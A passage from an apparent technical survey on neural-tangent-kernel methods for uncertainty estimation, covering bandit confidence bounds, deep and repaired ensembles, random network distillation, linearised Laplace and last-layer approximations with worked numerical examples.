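where $S$ is now the function norm of $h$. The noise term has no determinant in it, so it does not grow with the data. In return the theorem has stronger assumptions. The true reward must have a finite function norm under the NTK, and the training inputs must be independent of the noise. NeuralUCB violates the second condition, since it picks each option on the basis of earlier noisy rewards.

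The theorem covers every input on the sphere, but its printed proof covers only the finite set of contexts. The theorem's remainder also shrinks like $1/m$, while the proof's shrinks like $m^{-1/6}$. Both remainders go to zero as the network widens with the data held fixed, so the guarantee in the limit does not depend on which rate is right, but any calculation of the necessary width does. The score $\hat\sigma_t$ is the posterior standard deviation divided by $\sqrt\lambda$, so the norm term should be $\sqrt\lambda\,S$, as in NeuralUCB. The stated radius is large enough in this respect when $\lambda$ is at most 1, as it was in all of Salgia and colleagues' experiments.

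### Adaptively gathered data

The shorter interval, without the determinant, can still be used in a bandit problem if the algorithm restricts how its choices depend on the noise. *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret* (Kassraie and Krause, 2021) does this for neural networks. It starts with an algorithm that uses the NTK posterior mean and variance directly, assuming a bound on the function norm of the true reward, and then replaces the kernel with a trained network. In the paper's Sup variant, the algorithm groups past rounds by their uncertainty in a way that keeps the noise in a group's labels from influencing which inputs enter that group. The inputs within each group can then be treated as independent of the noise, so the shorter interval applies.

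The improvement appears in the regret bound, which depends on the information gain, the largest value that $\ln\det(I+\mathbf K/\lambda)$ can take for any $T$ inputs. Up to logarithmic factors, the information gain equals the worst-case effective dimension. For a ReLU network with $d$-dimensional inputs, the best known bound on it grows like $T^{(d-1)/d}$. NeuralUCB's regret bound is proportional to the information gain times $\sqrt T$, which for $d=20$ is $T^{1.45}$, more than the total number of rounds. Kassraie and Krause replace the information gain with its square root, which reduces the bound to $T^{0.975}$. The average regret per round now provably goes to zero, but halving the bound on it takes $2^{40}$ times as many rounds, or about a trillion. Smoother activations improve the rate, and for $s=2$ the exponent in Salgia and colleagues' bound is 0.93.

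These rates hold for the worst possible inputs. For inputs with several thousand dimensions, such as a language model's embeddings, the worst-case rate guarantees practically no progress. The guarantee is useful only if the actual inputs vary in few directions, as measured by the kernel. Computing the effective dimension of a given data set shows whether they do.

The Sup variants also perform poorly in practice because they keep trying clearly inferior options. Salgia and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that uses both ends of the interval to decide when to stop exploring. It keeps the better regret bound. In their experiments, it also had lower regret than NeuralUCB and the Sup variant.

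### The norm bound and the experiments

In all these theorems, the user has to supply the norm bound, $S$ or $B$, because data can refute such a bound but not confirm it. Apart from the noise and network-width terms, the interval's half-width is proportional to the bound. If the user doesn't know whether the norm is 2 or 20, the interval's width is therefore uncertain by nearly a factor of ten.

In practice, researchers have chosen this scale by hand. Salgia and colleagues set $S$ to 4 for their synthetic reward functions and to 1 for two classification data sets. Zhou and colleagues replaced their formula for the NeuralUCB radius $\gamma_t$ with a constant, picking the best of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Their networks had 20 hidden units in the synthetic problems and 100 on real data. On the real data, they also kept only the diagonal of $Z_t$ to save computation. They acknowledge that these widths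 are smaller than the theory requires, but add that the requirement is probably not tight.

NeuralUCB nevertheless had substantially lower regret than linear methods and a neural network that explored at random. It also did better than a variant that keeps the initial gradients fixed and updates only a ridge regression on them. That variant is closer to the kernel theory, so part of NeuralUCB's success seems to come from learning features, which is an error term to be bounded in the proof.

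Low regret is also weak evidence that intervals cover the truth. To achieve low regret, an algorithm only has to rank a few options well, which it can do even if all its scores are too small by the same factor. Deb and colleagues use no intervals. Their algorithms choose among options at random, with probabilities that depend on the gaps between the predicted values, and outperformed the earlier neural methods, including NeuralUCB, in their experiments.

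Under these theorems, a reward model's intervals hold with the stated probability on contexts fixed in advance if the labels are numerical rewards with sub-Gaussian noise, the model is trained with the penalised procedure above, the network is wide enough, and the norm bound is correct. With NeuralUCB's larger radius, they hold even when the learner chose its training examples adaptively from those contexts. Before computing any interval, the developer would have to set a numerical upper bound on the true reward function's norm under the NTK of that particular network.

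## What disagreement between separately trained wide networks measures

The guaranteed intervals require a bound on the true function's norm, which can't be determined from the data. Deep ensembles seem to avoid this problem. A developer trains several copies of a network on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and uses the variance of their outputs on a new input as the uncertainty estimate. This method needs neither a kernel matrix nor a norm bound. In the infinite-width limit, an exact formula for the variance shows what the disagreement measures.

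### The limiting distribution

In terms of the kernel-regression weights $w=\mathbf K^{-1}k(x)$, the earlier formula for the output of a fully trained wide network is

$$f_\infty(x)=w^\top y+\big[f_0(x)-w^\top u_0\big].$$

In the limit all members have the same kernel, so they share the weights $w$ and the term $w^\top y$. They differ only in the bracket, which depends on their untrained outputs. Those outputs are Gaussian with mean zero. Let $Q(x,x')$ be their covariance, $\mathbf Q$ its matrix on the training inputs, and $q(x)$ the vector of its values between $x$ and the training inputs. Lee and colleagues show that the trained outputs are also Gaussian over random starts, with mean $w^\top y$ and variance

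$$V(x)=Q(x,x)-2\,w^\top q(x)+w^\top\mathbf Q\,w .$$

The labels do not appear in $V$, so changing them would shift every member's output at a given input by the same amount and leave the spread unchanged.

The initialisation sets the scale of the ensemble's spread, and so the width of the error bars, much as the choice of norm bound did before. If we double the output of every untrained network, the NTK quadruples, but the factor of four cancels in $w$. The ensemble's mean prediction therefore stays the same, while its standard deviation doubles. The mirrored starting weights in the NeuralUCB proof make the untrained output exactly zero, so the members of an infinitely wide ensemble that starts this way agree on every input.

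### One training point and one test point

If we now train both layers of the one-hidden-layer ReLU network from the earlier examples, the gradients with respect to the output weights add a second term, equal to $Q$, to the NTK. For an input paired with itself, $Q$ is 0.5 and the NTK is $0.5+0.5=1$. For two inputs 60 degrees apart, $Q$ is 0.304 and the NTK is $0.167+0.304=0.471$.

Suppose there is one training input, with label 1, and the test input is 60 degrees away. The weight on the label is $0.471/1=0.471$, so the ensemble's mean prediction is 0.471. Its variance is

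$$V=0.5-2(0.471)(0.304)+(0.471)^2(0.5)=0.324 .$$

The Gaussian process with the NTK as its covariance has the same posterior mean, but its posterior variance is $1-0.471^2=0.778$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.88, compared with 0.57 for the ensemble. If the true function were a draw from that Gaussian process, the ensemble's nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only 79% of the time.

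We could try to fix this by multiplying the ensemble's variance by a constant, but the necessary constant depends on the test input.

| Angle to the training input | Ensemble variance | NTK posterior variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.115 | 0.358 | 0.32 |
| 60° | 0.324 | 0.778 | 0.42 |
| 90° | 0.462 | 0.975 | 0.47 |
| 180° | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.50 |

These ratios also show that no fixed Gaussian-process prior has the ensemble as its posterior. The prior's kernel would have to be the NTK or a multiple of it for the posterior mean to weight the labels as the ensemble does on every training set. But to match the ensemble's variance, that multiple would have to be 0.32 at 30 degrees and 0.50 on the opposite side.

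The mismatch arises because the kernel that governs training differs from the kernel of the randomly initialized networks. $V$ is the variance of $f_0(x)$ minus a weighted copy of the untrained output at the training input. Bayesian inference with the untrained networks as the prior would use the weight that minimizes this variance, $0.304/0.5=0.609$, which would give a variance of 0.315. Gradient descent uses a weight of 0.471, so its variance is slightly larger.

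Lee and colleagues describe two cases in which the weights agree. In the first, only the last layer is trained, and the hidden layers stay at their random initialization. The NTK then consists of $Q$ alone, and each trained network is an exact draw from the posterior with prior covariance $Q$. In the second, the network has no nonlinearity and no biases, and its two kernels are proportional. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with 100 wide networks, the posterior based on $Q$ was similar to, but noticeably different from, the ensemble's distribution.

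### Adding the missing variance

*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) proposes a small change that turns the ensemble into a sample from the NTK posterior. The untrained output has covariance $Q$, which matches only the last layer's part of the NTK. The change adds the part from the earlier layers, which is missing from the initial randomness.

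For each member, they draw a second set of random weights and set its last layer to zero. Call the result $\theta^*$. They then add to the network's output the function

$$\delta(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top\theta^* ,$$

which stays fixed during training. In the limit, $\delta$ is a Gaussian process that is independent of $f_0$ and has exactly the missing covariance. The sum $f_0+\delta$ therefore starts with the full NTK as its covariance. Training fits the sum to the labels, and the gradients are those of the original network because $\delta$ contains no trainable parameters. The weights and the initial randomness now come from the same kernel, so each trained member is a draw from the posterior.

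In the example at 60 degrees, $\delta$ contributes a variance of 0.454 after training. Adding the ensemble's 0.324 gives the posterior variance, 0.778. He and colleagues prove that the same ordering holds in general. The repaired ensemble's variance is never lower than a standard ensemble's, which is never lower than that of the posterior based on $Q$. Computing $\delta$ takes one extra derivative calculation per input, which is negligible compared with the computation needed to train the ensemble.

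The repaired ensemble estimates $\sigma(x)$, the standard deviation from the guaranteed intervals, without inverting a kernel matrix. A guarantee for a fixed true function still requires a bound on that function's norm.

He and colleagues first checked the method on 20 noisy points from the curve $x\sin x$, in two clusters, using networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. Only the repaired ensemble matched the exact NTK posterior. The others were overconfident away from the data. They then trained ensembles on the first 700,000 records of a flight-delay data set ordered by date. The repaired ensembles did slightly worse than standard ones on the records that came next, but better on flights from later in the year.

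For image classification, they trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST digits and tested them on a mixture of digits and letters. Among predictions made with at least 60% confidence, the repaired ensembles had an error rate more than 15 percentage points lower than any alternative. On the digits alone, their error rate was about 0.2 percentage points higher. A similar test with CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers showed no clear difference.

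These results support the claim that standard ensembles are too confident on unfamiliar inputs. They are weaker evidence that the NTK posterior has the right width, because any method that widens the error bars would be more cautious on letters. He et al. also found that the scale of the classification targets relative to the kernel mattered a good deal, and they tuned this scale.

### Noisy labels

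Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek (*Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel*, 2024) show how to handle noisy labels with ordinary training. As in NeuralUCB, they penalise distance from the starting weights, here by adding $\beta\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ to the mean squared error over $N$ examples. In the kernel regime, the trained network then gives the posterior mean for Gaussian label noise of variance $N\beta$, apart from the contribution of its random initial weights.

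They remove that contribution by adding the untrained network's output to each label before training and subtracting it from the prediction afterwards. The random terms cancel, so a single training run gives the kernel ridge prediction.

They estimate the posterior variance with a few more networks. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise variance, $U_i$ the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix and $\lambda_i$ its eigenvalues. If $p_i(x)$ is the prediction of a network trained with the entries of $U_i$ as its labels, the posterior variance is

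$$K(x,x)-\sum_i\lambda_i\,p_i(x)^2-\sigma^2\,\|(\mathbf K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k(x)\|^2 .$$

One network per training example would be far too many. But every subtracted term is positive, so keeping only the largest eigenvalues and dropping the last term gives an upper bound on the variance. In the 60-degree example with $\sigma^2=0.1$, the exact variance is 0.798 and the bound without the last term is 0.817. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues tested the method on one toy problem with a one-dimensional input, where five extra networks gave error bars that looked much like the exact ones. The number of eigenvectors needed for a large data set is an open question, and a kernel matrix with many sizeable eigenvalues would require many networks.

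He et al. handle label noise by drawing posterior samples. They add fresh random noise to each network's training labels and penalise the distance between its weights and their starting values. Without the fresh noise, the spread of the networks' predictions would leave out the uncertainty that noisy labels cause.

### Separating training randomness from data randomness

A frequentist has a different complaint about ensembles. A confidence interval should reflect how the prediction would change with a fresh data set, but all members of an ensemble see the same data. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, therefore split the error of a trained network into three parts:

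- Approximation error is the gap between the truth and what the method would learn from unlimited data.
- Data variability comes from having one particular finite data set.
- Procedural variability comes from random choices in training, here only the starting weights.

Averaging $m$ networks divides the procedural variance by $m$ and does not change the other two parts. Huang and colleagues remove the procedural part completely, in the limit, with one auxiliary network. It starts from the same weights as the main network and trains on the same inputs, but its labels are the average output of untrained networks, which is zero for the usual initialisation. With zero labels, it converges to $f_0(x)-w^\top u_0$, the random term in the main network's output, so subtracting the auxiliary output leaves $w^\top y$.

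Suppose the untrained network in our example outputs −0.4 on the training input and 0.8 on the test input. After training on the label 1, it outputs $0.8+0.471\times1.4=1.46$ on the test input. The auxiliary network outputs $0.8+0.471\times0.4=0.99$. The difference is 0.47, which is the mean of an infinite ensemble. The label shift of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues gives the same answer with only one network, although they present it as a way to set the prior mean to zero.

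Huang and colleagues tested the cancellation at finite width in prediction experiments, using networks with two hidden layers of $32n$ units each for $n$ training examples. With 16 input dimensions and 1,024 examples, the mean squared error was 0.00316 for a single network and 0.00074 for the corrected one. If the difference is procedural variance, ensembles of two and five networks should have errors of 0.00195 and 0.00123. Their measured errors were 0.00191 and 0.00120. More than three quarters of the single network's error thus came from its random initialization. But with 32,768 units per layer, these networks were far wider relative to the data than practical networks are.

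To construct intervals, Huang and colleagues combine the corrected predictor with two resampling methods that require few networks. The first, batching, splits the data into at least two parts, trains a corrected predictor on each, and applies the usual $t$-interval for the mean of a few measurements. With two parts, this takes four networks. If the two predictions are 0.40 and 0.44, the 95% interval is $0.42\pm0.25$. Its half-width is more than six times the gap between the predictions because two measurements give a poor estimate of variability. The second method, the cheap bootstrap, compares the prediction from the full data set with one from a random resample of it, which also takes at least four networks. Neither method requires a norm bound, and the coverage of both intervals approaches exactly 95% as the data set grows, assuming the kernel regime and some regularity conditions.

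The coverage experiments used sums of sines with 2 to 16 input dimensions and 128 to 1,024 examples. Each of the 16 settings had 100 generated data sets, and coverage was the share of them for which the interval contained the true value at one test point. The nominal 95% intervals had coverage between 95% and 99% with batching and between 97% and 100% with the cheap bootstrap. Intervals from dropout, a common method that switches off random units, had coverage between 86% and 99%. With two input dimensions, the width of the batching intervals fell from 0.044 to 0.015 as the data set grew eightfold, consistent with the expected $1/\sqrt n$ rate. Coverage was lower in a few further experiments on other data sets.

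This test was easy because each input coordinate lay between 0 and 0.2, where the sine differs from a straight line by at most 0.0013, and the test point was at the centre of the training region. The method can fail badly away from the data. In our example, the kernel value between the only training input and a test input opposite it is zero. The corrected prediction at that test input is therefore zero whatever the label, so every resample gives the same prediction and the interval has zero width. The ensemble variance there is 0.5 and the posterior variance is 1. Members of an ordinary ensemble disagree on unfamiliar inputs because of their random initialization, which Huang and colleagues remove as noise.

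The intervals are also designed to cover the function the method would learn from unlimited data, which may differ from the true function. Huang and colleagues treat the difference as negligible because wide networks can approximate any continuous function. But if the penalty does not shrink toward zero as the data set grows, the method learns a smoothed version of the true function, and the intervals do not account for the smoothing.

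### The prediction error of a single network

Training an ensemble of large models takes a lot of compute. Random network distillation takes less and uses two networks: a target with fixed random weights, and a predictor trained to match the target's outputs on the training inputs. The predictor's error on a new input is the uncertainty estimate. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in the infinite-width limit this error measures the same thing as the spread of an ensemble's predictions.

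The reason is visible in the formula for a trained network. If $u_0$ is now the untrained predictor as a function and $g$ the target, the error after training is

$$\big(u_0(x)-g(x)\big)-\sum_i w_i\,\big(u_0(x_i)-g(x_i)\big).$$

This is the earlier random bracket with $u_0-g$ in place of $f_0$. Since $u_0$ and $g$ are independent and each has covariance $Q$, their difference has covariance $2Q$, so half the expected squared error equals $V(x)$. One of the paper's formulas omits the factor of one half, but its main theorem includes it. In the 60-degree example, the expected squared error is 0.648, twice the ensemble variance of 0.324.

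A single squared error is a very noisy estimate of its expectation, so in practice both networks have many outputs that share their hidden layers. In the infinite-width limit these outputs are independent, and $M$ of them estimate the variance exactly as well as $M+1$ separate networks. Four outputs, or five networks, give a standard deviation that is usually between 0.35 and 1.67 times the right value. Getting within 10% takes about 200 outputs. The outputs are no longer independent in a finite network that learns features, because they all train the same hidden layers and so affect one another.

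An earlier paper, *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025), extends the idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent has to predict the total future reward of an action. It again compares a learner with a fixed random network $g$. The learner trains on artificial rewards. The reward for each step is $g$ at the current situation minus a discounted $g$ at the next one, which makes $g$ the correct prediction of total future reward. The learner can recover $g$ only if the data cover what the agent will do later, so its error reflects gaps in the data further along the agent's path. In the limit, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble that predicts total future reward.

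They tested this in a simulated grid where an agent has to open a door of a given colour. The data came from an agent that failed systematically at some tasks. New agents could reject the tasks they were most uncertain about, and were then given one of the rest. In the largest grids, the average return was 6.72 with the new method, 6.53 with an ensemble of 35 networks, 4.64 with an ensemble of three, and 3.39 when the agent rejected tasks at random. The new method and the ensembles depended on network width in similar ways. Like low regret in the bandit experiments, these returns are not evidence about the size of the error bars.

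### Errors that all members share

In random network distillation, the predictor never sees the real labels, yet its error matches the variance of an ensemble trained on them. So in the limit, that variance cannot depend on whether the network's assumptions suit the function it is learning. If the true function is $h$ and the labels are noise-free, each member's error is

$$h(x)-f_\infty(x)=\big[h(x)-w^\top y\big]-\big[f_0(x)-w^\top u_0\big].$$

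The spread measures the second bracket. The first is the same for all members, and averaging more of them does not reduce it.

Suppose the true function in the 60-degree example is 1 at the training input and 3 at the test input. The ensemble's mean prediction at the test input is 0.47 and its standard deviation is 0.57, so the true value is more than four standard deviations away. A function with these two values need not be especially complicated, since the simplest one has a norm of 3.04. With that norm as the bound, the guaranteed interval would just reach the true value. Adding a thousand members to the ensemble would estimate the standard deviation of 0.57 more precisely but would not make it larger.

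The repaired ensemble has a larger standard deviation, 0.88, but this too does not depend on the labels, and the truth would be almost three standard deviations from the ensemble's mean. In finite networks, the labels have some effect on the spread, because each member has a slightly different kernel and feature learning changes it further. Whether this effect is large where the shared error is large cannot be determined from the theory and has to be tested in experiments with actual reward models.

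Bias in the labels causes another shared error. Suppose the people who compare responses tend to prefer longer ones, regardless of quality. All members of a reward-model ensemble learn this preference from the same comparisons, so they can agree closely on a score that is too high for a long response. Resampling the data does not help because each resample contains the same bias. The norm-based intervals do not account for it either, because they assume that label errors average to zero.

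## Using a finite network's own kernel and fitting the scale to data

Supporters of the second main view use the kernel formula only for the relative sizes of uncertainties, and they set the width of the intervals by fitting a single multiplier to data. This requires a prediction with twice the score of another to be about twice as uncertain. So far, the width has instead come from theory, through either an assumed norm bound or the random initial weights.

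With no guarantee to preserve, we also don't need to assume an infinitely wide network. We can compute the formula with the finite network's gradients at its trained parameters $\hat\theta$. These gradients reflect the features the network learned, and some evidence favours using them. In *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) tested the repaired ensemble of He and colleagues on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, and its error bars were very small. Wilson and colleagues suspect that the infinite-width kernel was a poor approximation, since linearising the trained network gave error bars that contained the curve. That was one toy problem, but NeuralUCB's advantage over its variant with fixed initial gradients also supports using the trained network's gradients.

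### From curvature to predictive variance

This method is known as the linearised Laplace approximation, and its usual derivation makes no mention of wide networks. Suppose that the labels have Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, and that each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation $\gamma$. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior probability of the weights is

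$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\frac1{2s^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i;\theta)-y_i\big)^2+\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{2\gamma^2}.$$

Ordinary training with weight decay finds a minimum $\hat\theta$ of this function. The Laplace approximation replaces $\mathcal L$ near the minimum by a quadratic, which makes the posterior a Gaussian centred on $\hat\theta$. Its covariance is the inverse of the curvature matrix, the matrix of second derivatives:

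$$H=\frac1{s^2}\sum_i\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top+\frac1{s^2}\sum_i\big(f(x_i;\hat\theta)-y_i\big)\nabla^2_\theta f(x_i;\hat\theta)+\frac1{\gamma^2}I,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is now the gradient at $\hat\theta$. The second sum is small when the network fits its labels well, and it vanishes for a model that is linear in its parameters. Dropping it gives the generalised Gauss–Newton approximation. With $F=\sum_i\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$ and $\lambda=s^2/\gamma^2$, what remains is $(F+\lambda I)/s^2$.

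The last step replaces the network by its linearisation around $\hat\theta$. A change in the parameters then changes the output on $x$ by $\phi(x)^\top(\theta-\hat\theta)$, and the variance of the output is

$$V(x)=s^2\,\phi(x)^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi(x)=\gamma^2\,\sigma^2_\lambda(x).$$

The second equality is a standard matrix identity. $\sigma^2_\lambda$ is the posterior variance from kernel ridge regression with the trained network's empirical NTK as the kernel. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) states this equivalence, and *AdaptNTK* (Ananth and Yue, 2026) derives the parameter form from the kernel form. The matrix $F+\lambda I$ is also NeuralUCB's design matrix, except that NeuralUCB scales by width and $F$ uses the final network's gradients throughout.

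The classical justification for the Laplace approximation assumes that the amount of data grows while the number of parameters stays fixed. But Wilson and colleagues point out that modern networks often have more parameters than data. $F$ is then zero in most directions of parameter space, so the posterior variance in those directions stays at its prior value, $\gamma^2$. The width of an error bar on an unfamiliar input therefore depends mostly on the choice of $\gamma$.

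Other losses change the weights in the sum. For a Bradley–Terry comparison in which the model gives response $A$ a probability $P$ of winning, the contribution to the curvature is

$$P(1-P)\,\big(\phi(A)-\phi(B)\big)\big(\phi(A)-\phi(B)\big)^\top.$$

The factor $P(1-P)$ is 0.25 when $P$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $P$ is 99%, so comparisons the model already predicts confidently hardly reduce the variance. Unregularised training keeps widening the reward differences, so training for longer with the features held fixed would increase the calculated uncertainty even though the data are the same.

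### Two ways to fit the scale

One way to choose $\gamma$ uses only the training data. The marginal likelihood is the probability density of the observed labels, averaged over all the functions that the prior allows. For a Gaussian process with mean zero, its negative logarithm is

$$\tfrac12\,y^\top(\gamma^2\mathbf K+s^2I)^{-1}y+\tfrac12\ln\det(\gamma^2\mathbf K+s^2I)+\tfrac n2\ln 2\pi .$$

The first term is large if $\gamma$ is too small to explain the labels, and the second grows with $\gamma$. Without noise the best compromise is

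$$\hat\gamma^2=\frac{y^\top\mathbf K^{-1}y}{n},$$

the squared norm of the simplest fit divided by the number of labels.

In the first example, with two training inputs 60 degrees apart and both labels equal to 1, the squared norm is 3 and $\hat\gamma$ is 1.22. The nominal 95% half-width is 0.79 at the midpoint and 1.67 on the opposite side. If the labels are 1 and −1, $\hat\gamma$ rises to 1.73 and the half-widths rise to 1.12 and 2.36. The labels therefore affect the width, unlike in an infinitely wide ensemble. But the formula assumes that the true function is about as large in each direction the data leave open as in the directions they determine, and the training labels can't confirm that.

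This calculation has to change for a trained network, because using the network's output as the prior mean would leave almost no error on the training labels and make the best $\gamma$ close to zero. Linearised Laplace keeps the prior on the weights instead. Setting the derivative of its approximate marginal likelihood to zero gives $\gamma^2=\|\hat\theta\|^2/d$, where $d=\operatorname{tr}\,F(F+\lambda I)^{-1}$ measures how many directions in parameter space the data determine.

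The alternative is to fit the scale on held-out data. The standard deviation is proportional to $\gamma$ when there is no noise term, so Wilson and colleagues compute the relative scores once and then search for the multiplier with the lowest calibration error on a validation set. Calibration error compares the nominal coverage of intervals with the share of labels they contain, over a range of confidence levels. But the validation labels include noise, and the scores measure only epistemic uncertainty. The fitted multiplier therefore enlarges the scores to account for the noise as well, so the intervals are calibrated for new labels instead of the underlying function.

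Held-out comparisons for a reward model contain no numerical rewards from which to calculate an error, but a developer could fit the scale through the predicted probabilities. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues do this for image classifiers in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026). They pick the scale that makes held-out labels most probable, using an approximation that divides each output by $\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$, where $v$ is the output's variance. For a reward difference of 2 with a variance of 4, the same correction lowers the predicted probability of preference from 88% to 78%. A scale fitted this way would also reflect any other cause of overconfidence, such as reward differences that are too large by the same factor on familiar and unfamiliar responses.

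### Sampling from the linearised network

With $p$ parameters, $F$ is a $p\times p$ matrix. For the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, $F$ would have $1.5\times10^{16}$ entries and take up about 60 petabytes. The kernel matrix has only one row for each output on each training example, but the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of rows. Some methods therefore keep only the diagonal of $F$ or simplified blocks for each layer, and others use a low-rank approximation.

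Wilson and colleagues avoid forming either matrix by drawing samples:

1. Train the network as usual and linearise it around $\hat\theta$.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\gamma$ to all the parameters.
3. Starting there, train the linearised network on the original data by gradient descent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically ten times, and take the mean and variance of the predictions.

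Gradient descent on the linear model moves the parameters only along combinations of the training gradients, so it removes the part of the noise that affects the training outputs and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. The spread at a new input therefore comes from the part of $\phi(x)$ that is perpendicular to every training gradient, and the variance of the output is $\gamma^2\sigma^2(x)$. This method doesn't need the fixed random function that He et al. had to add to supply the variance of the earlier layers, because the noise in step 2 already covers every layer.

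Wilson and colleagues prove that the samples have this distribution if the gradients at the training inputs are linearly independent, which means that the empirical kernel matrix is positive definite. For full-batch gradient descent, the proof also requires a strictly convex loss that has a minimum. For stochastic gradient descent, it requires a strongly convex loss and an exact fit to the data. The squared loss meets these conditions, but cross-entropy does not, and neither does the Bradley–Terry loss when the model can fit every comparison. Wilson and colleagues still apply the method to classifiers, stopping training early and choosing $\gamma$ by rules of thumb.

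The theorem concerns agreement with a Gaussian-process posterior and does not establish whether that posterior covers the truth. The method still requires a choice of $\gamma$, although Wilson and colleagues present the absence of an artificial prior as an advantage over linearised Laplace. Their 2026 paper equates the spread of the starting points with the scale of a Gaussian prior.

They tested the sampling method on nine standard regression data sets against ensembles of ten networks, linearised Laplace and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to parameters collected late in training. The sampling method had the lowest or nearly the lowest calibration error on all nine. On the Protein data, sampling took 1.4 seconds and training the ensemble took 1,015 seconds. On the large Song data set, the times were 92 and 2,563 seconds. The ensembles had better negative log-likelihood, which measures accuracy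 and uncertainty together, on six of the nine data sets, although some of these differences were within the noise.

Two details weaken the calibration result. The sampling method had its scale fitted on validation data, but the ensembles did not. Also, the reported errors are probably averages of squared gaps in coverage, so an error of 0.002 would mean a typical gap of four or five percentage points. The reported error for the Kin8nm data, with about 1,200 test points, is 0.000, whereas chance alone would produce an average unsquared gap of about 0.01 even for perfect intervals.

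On the CCPP power-plant data, linearised Laplace had a calibration error of 0.163, compared with 0.000 for the sampling method. Both use nearly the same variance formula with the same gradients, so the difference probably comes from how the experimenters set the noise and the scale.

The method was about as good as ensembles at flagging unfamiliar inputs to image classifiers. For a small network trained on MNIST digits, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.930 for the sampling method and 0.932 for the ensemble. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the AUC was 0.904 for sampling and 0.876 for the ensemble. On MNIST, sampling took 106 seconds and the ensemble took 2,845. Sampling also requires a trained network, which took another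 257 seconds, so the full procedure was about 8 times faster than the ensemble. For CIFAR-10, Wilson and colleagues used the test images as the validation set, so those results are probably too favourable.

### Sketching, and a use in chemistry

Ananth and Yue keep the closed formula and shorten the gradient vectors instead. They multiply each gradient by a fixed random matrix, called a sketch, which maps millions of entries to a much smaller number $q$ while roughly preserving inner products. Their theorem covers a set of $m$ inputs chosen before the random matrix is drawn. If $q$ is at least a constant times $(d_\lambda+\ln(m/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the sketched variance $\tilde U$ and the exact variance $U=\sigma^2_\lambda$ satisfy

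$$|\tilde U(x)-U(x)|\le\varepsilon\,\big(\lambda+U(x)\big)$$

for all of them. Here $d_\lambda$ is roughly the number of directions in which the gradients have a squared size above $\lambda$, and it can be far smaller than the number of parameters. The bound is weak for very certain predictions. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, a variance of 0.05 could be off by 0.105.

Their application is a network that predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and from it the forces that drive a molecular simulation. Reference calculations from quantum chemistry are expensive, so they want to run them only where the network is uncertain. The variance does not depend on labels for fixed gradients, so the program can update it as soon as it selects an arrangement:

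$$U_{\rm new}(x)=U(x)-\frac{U(x,x')^2}{\lambda+U(x')},$$

where $x'$ is the selected arrangement and $U(x,x')$ the posterior covariance. In the earlier first-layer kernel with $\lambda=0.1$, every input starts with a variance of 0.5. Selecting one input lowers the variance to 0.14 for an input 10 degrees away, but only to 0.45 for one 60 degrees away. The next selection therefore avoids near-duplicates.

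On simulated trajectories of small molecules that the network had not trained on, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the force errors, the highest among the methods compared. Keeping only the most certain predictions gave about the same errors as doing so with a three-network ensemble. In active learning, AdaptNTK gave the lowest force errors on both data sets, and each cycle on a data set of chemical reactions ran 2.6 times as fast as with the ensemble. Like low regret in the bandit experiments, these results support the relative sizes of the scores but give no information about their scale.

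### What is lost when earlier layers stay fixed

The approximation that needs the least compute holds every layer except the last at its trained value. The gradient with respect to the last layer is the last-layer embedding, so the matrix has a few thousand rows instead of millions or billions. Papers on reward models commonly use this approximation.

Split the gradient into $\phi_E(x)$ for the earlier layers and $\phi_L(x)$ for the last. Inverting the curvature matrix in blocks shows exactly how much variance disappears if the prior and noise stay the same:

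$$V_{\rm all}(x)-V_{\rm last}(x)=u(x)^\top C\,u(x),\qquad u(x)=\phi_E(x)-A\,\phi_L(x).$$

$C$ is the posterior covariance of the earlier layers' parameters, and $A$ contains the coefficients of a ridge regression that predicts the earlier gradients from the embeddings on the training data. The loss is never negative. It is small if the embedding predicts the earlier gradients well at $x$, or if the data have determined the parameters involved. It can be large for an unfamiliar input whose embedding resembles that of a familiar input.

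The one-hidden-layer network with a single training input shows how much of this loss a fitted scale can repair.

| Angle to the training input | Variance, all layers | Variance, last layer | Factor needed for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.358 | 0.112 | 1.79 |
| 60° | 0.778 | 0.315 | 1.57 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.41 |

Fixing the first layer removes between half and two thirds of the variance, but most of that loss is a common factor, which fitting the scale corrects for. If we fit the scale at 30 degrees, the last-layer intervals on the opposite side are only 26% wider than those from the full kernel.

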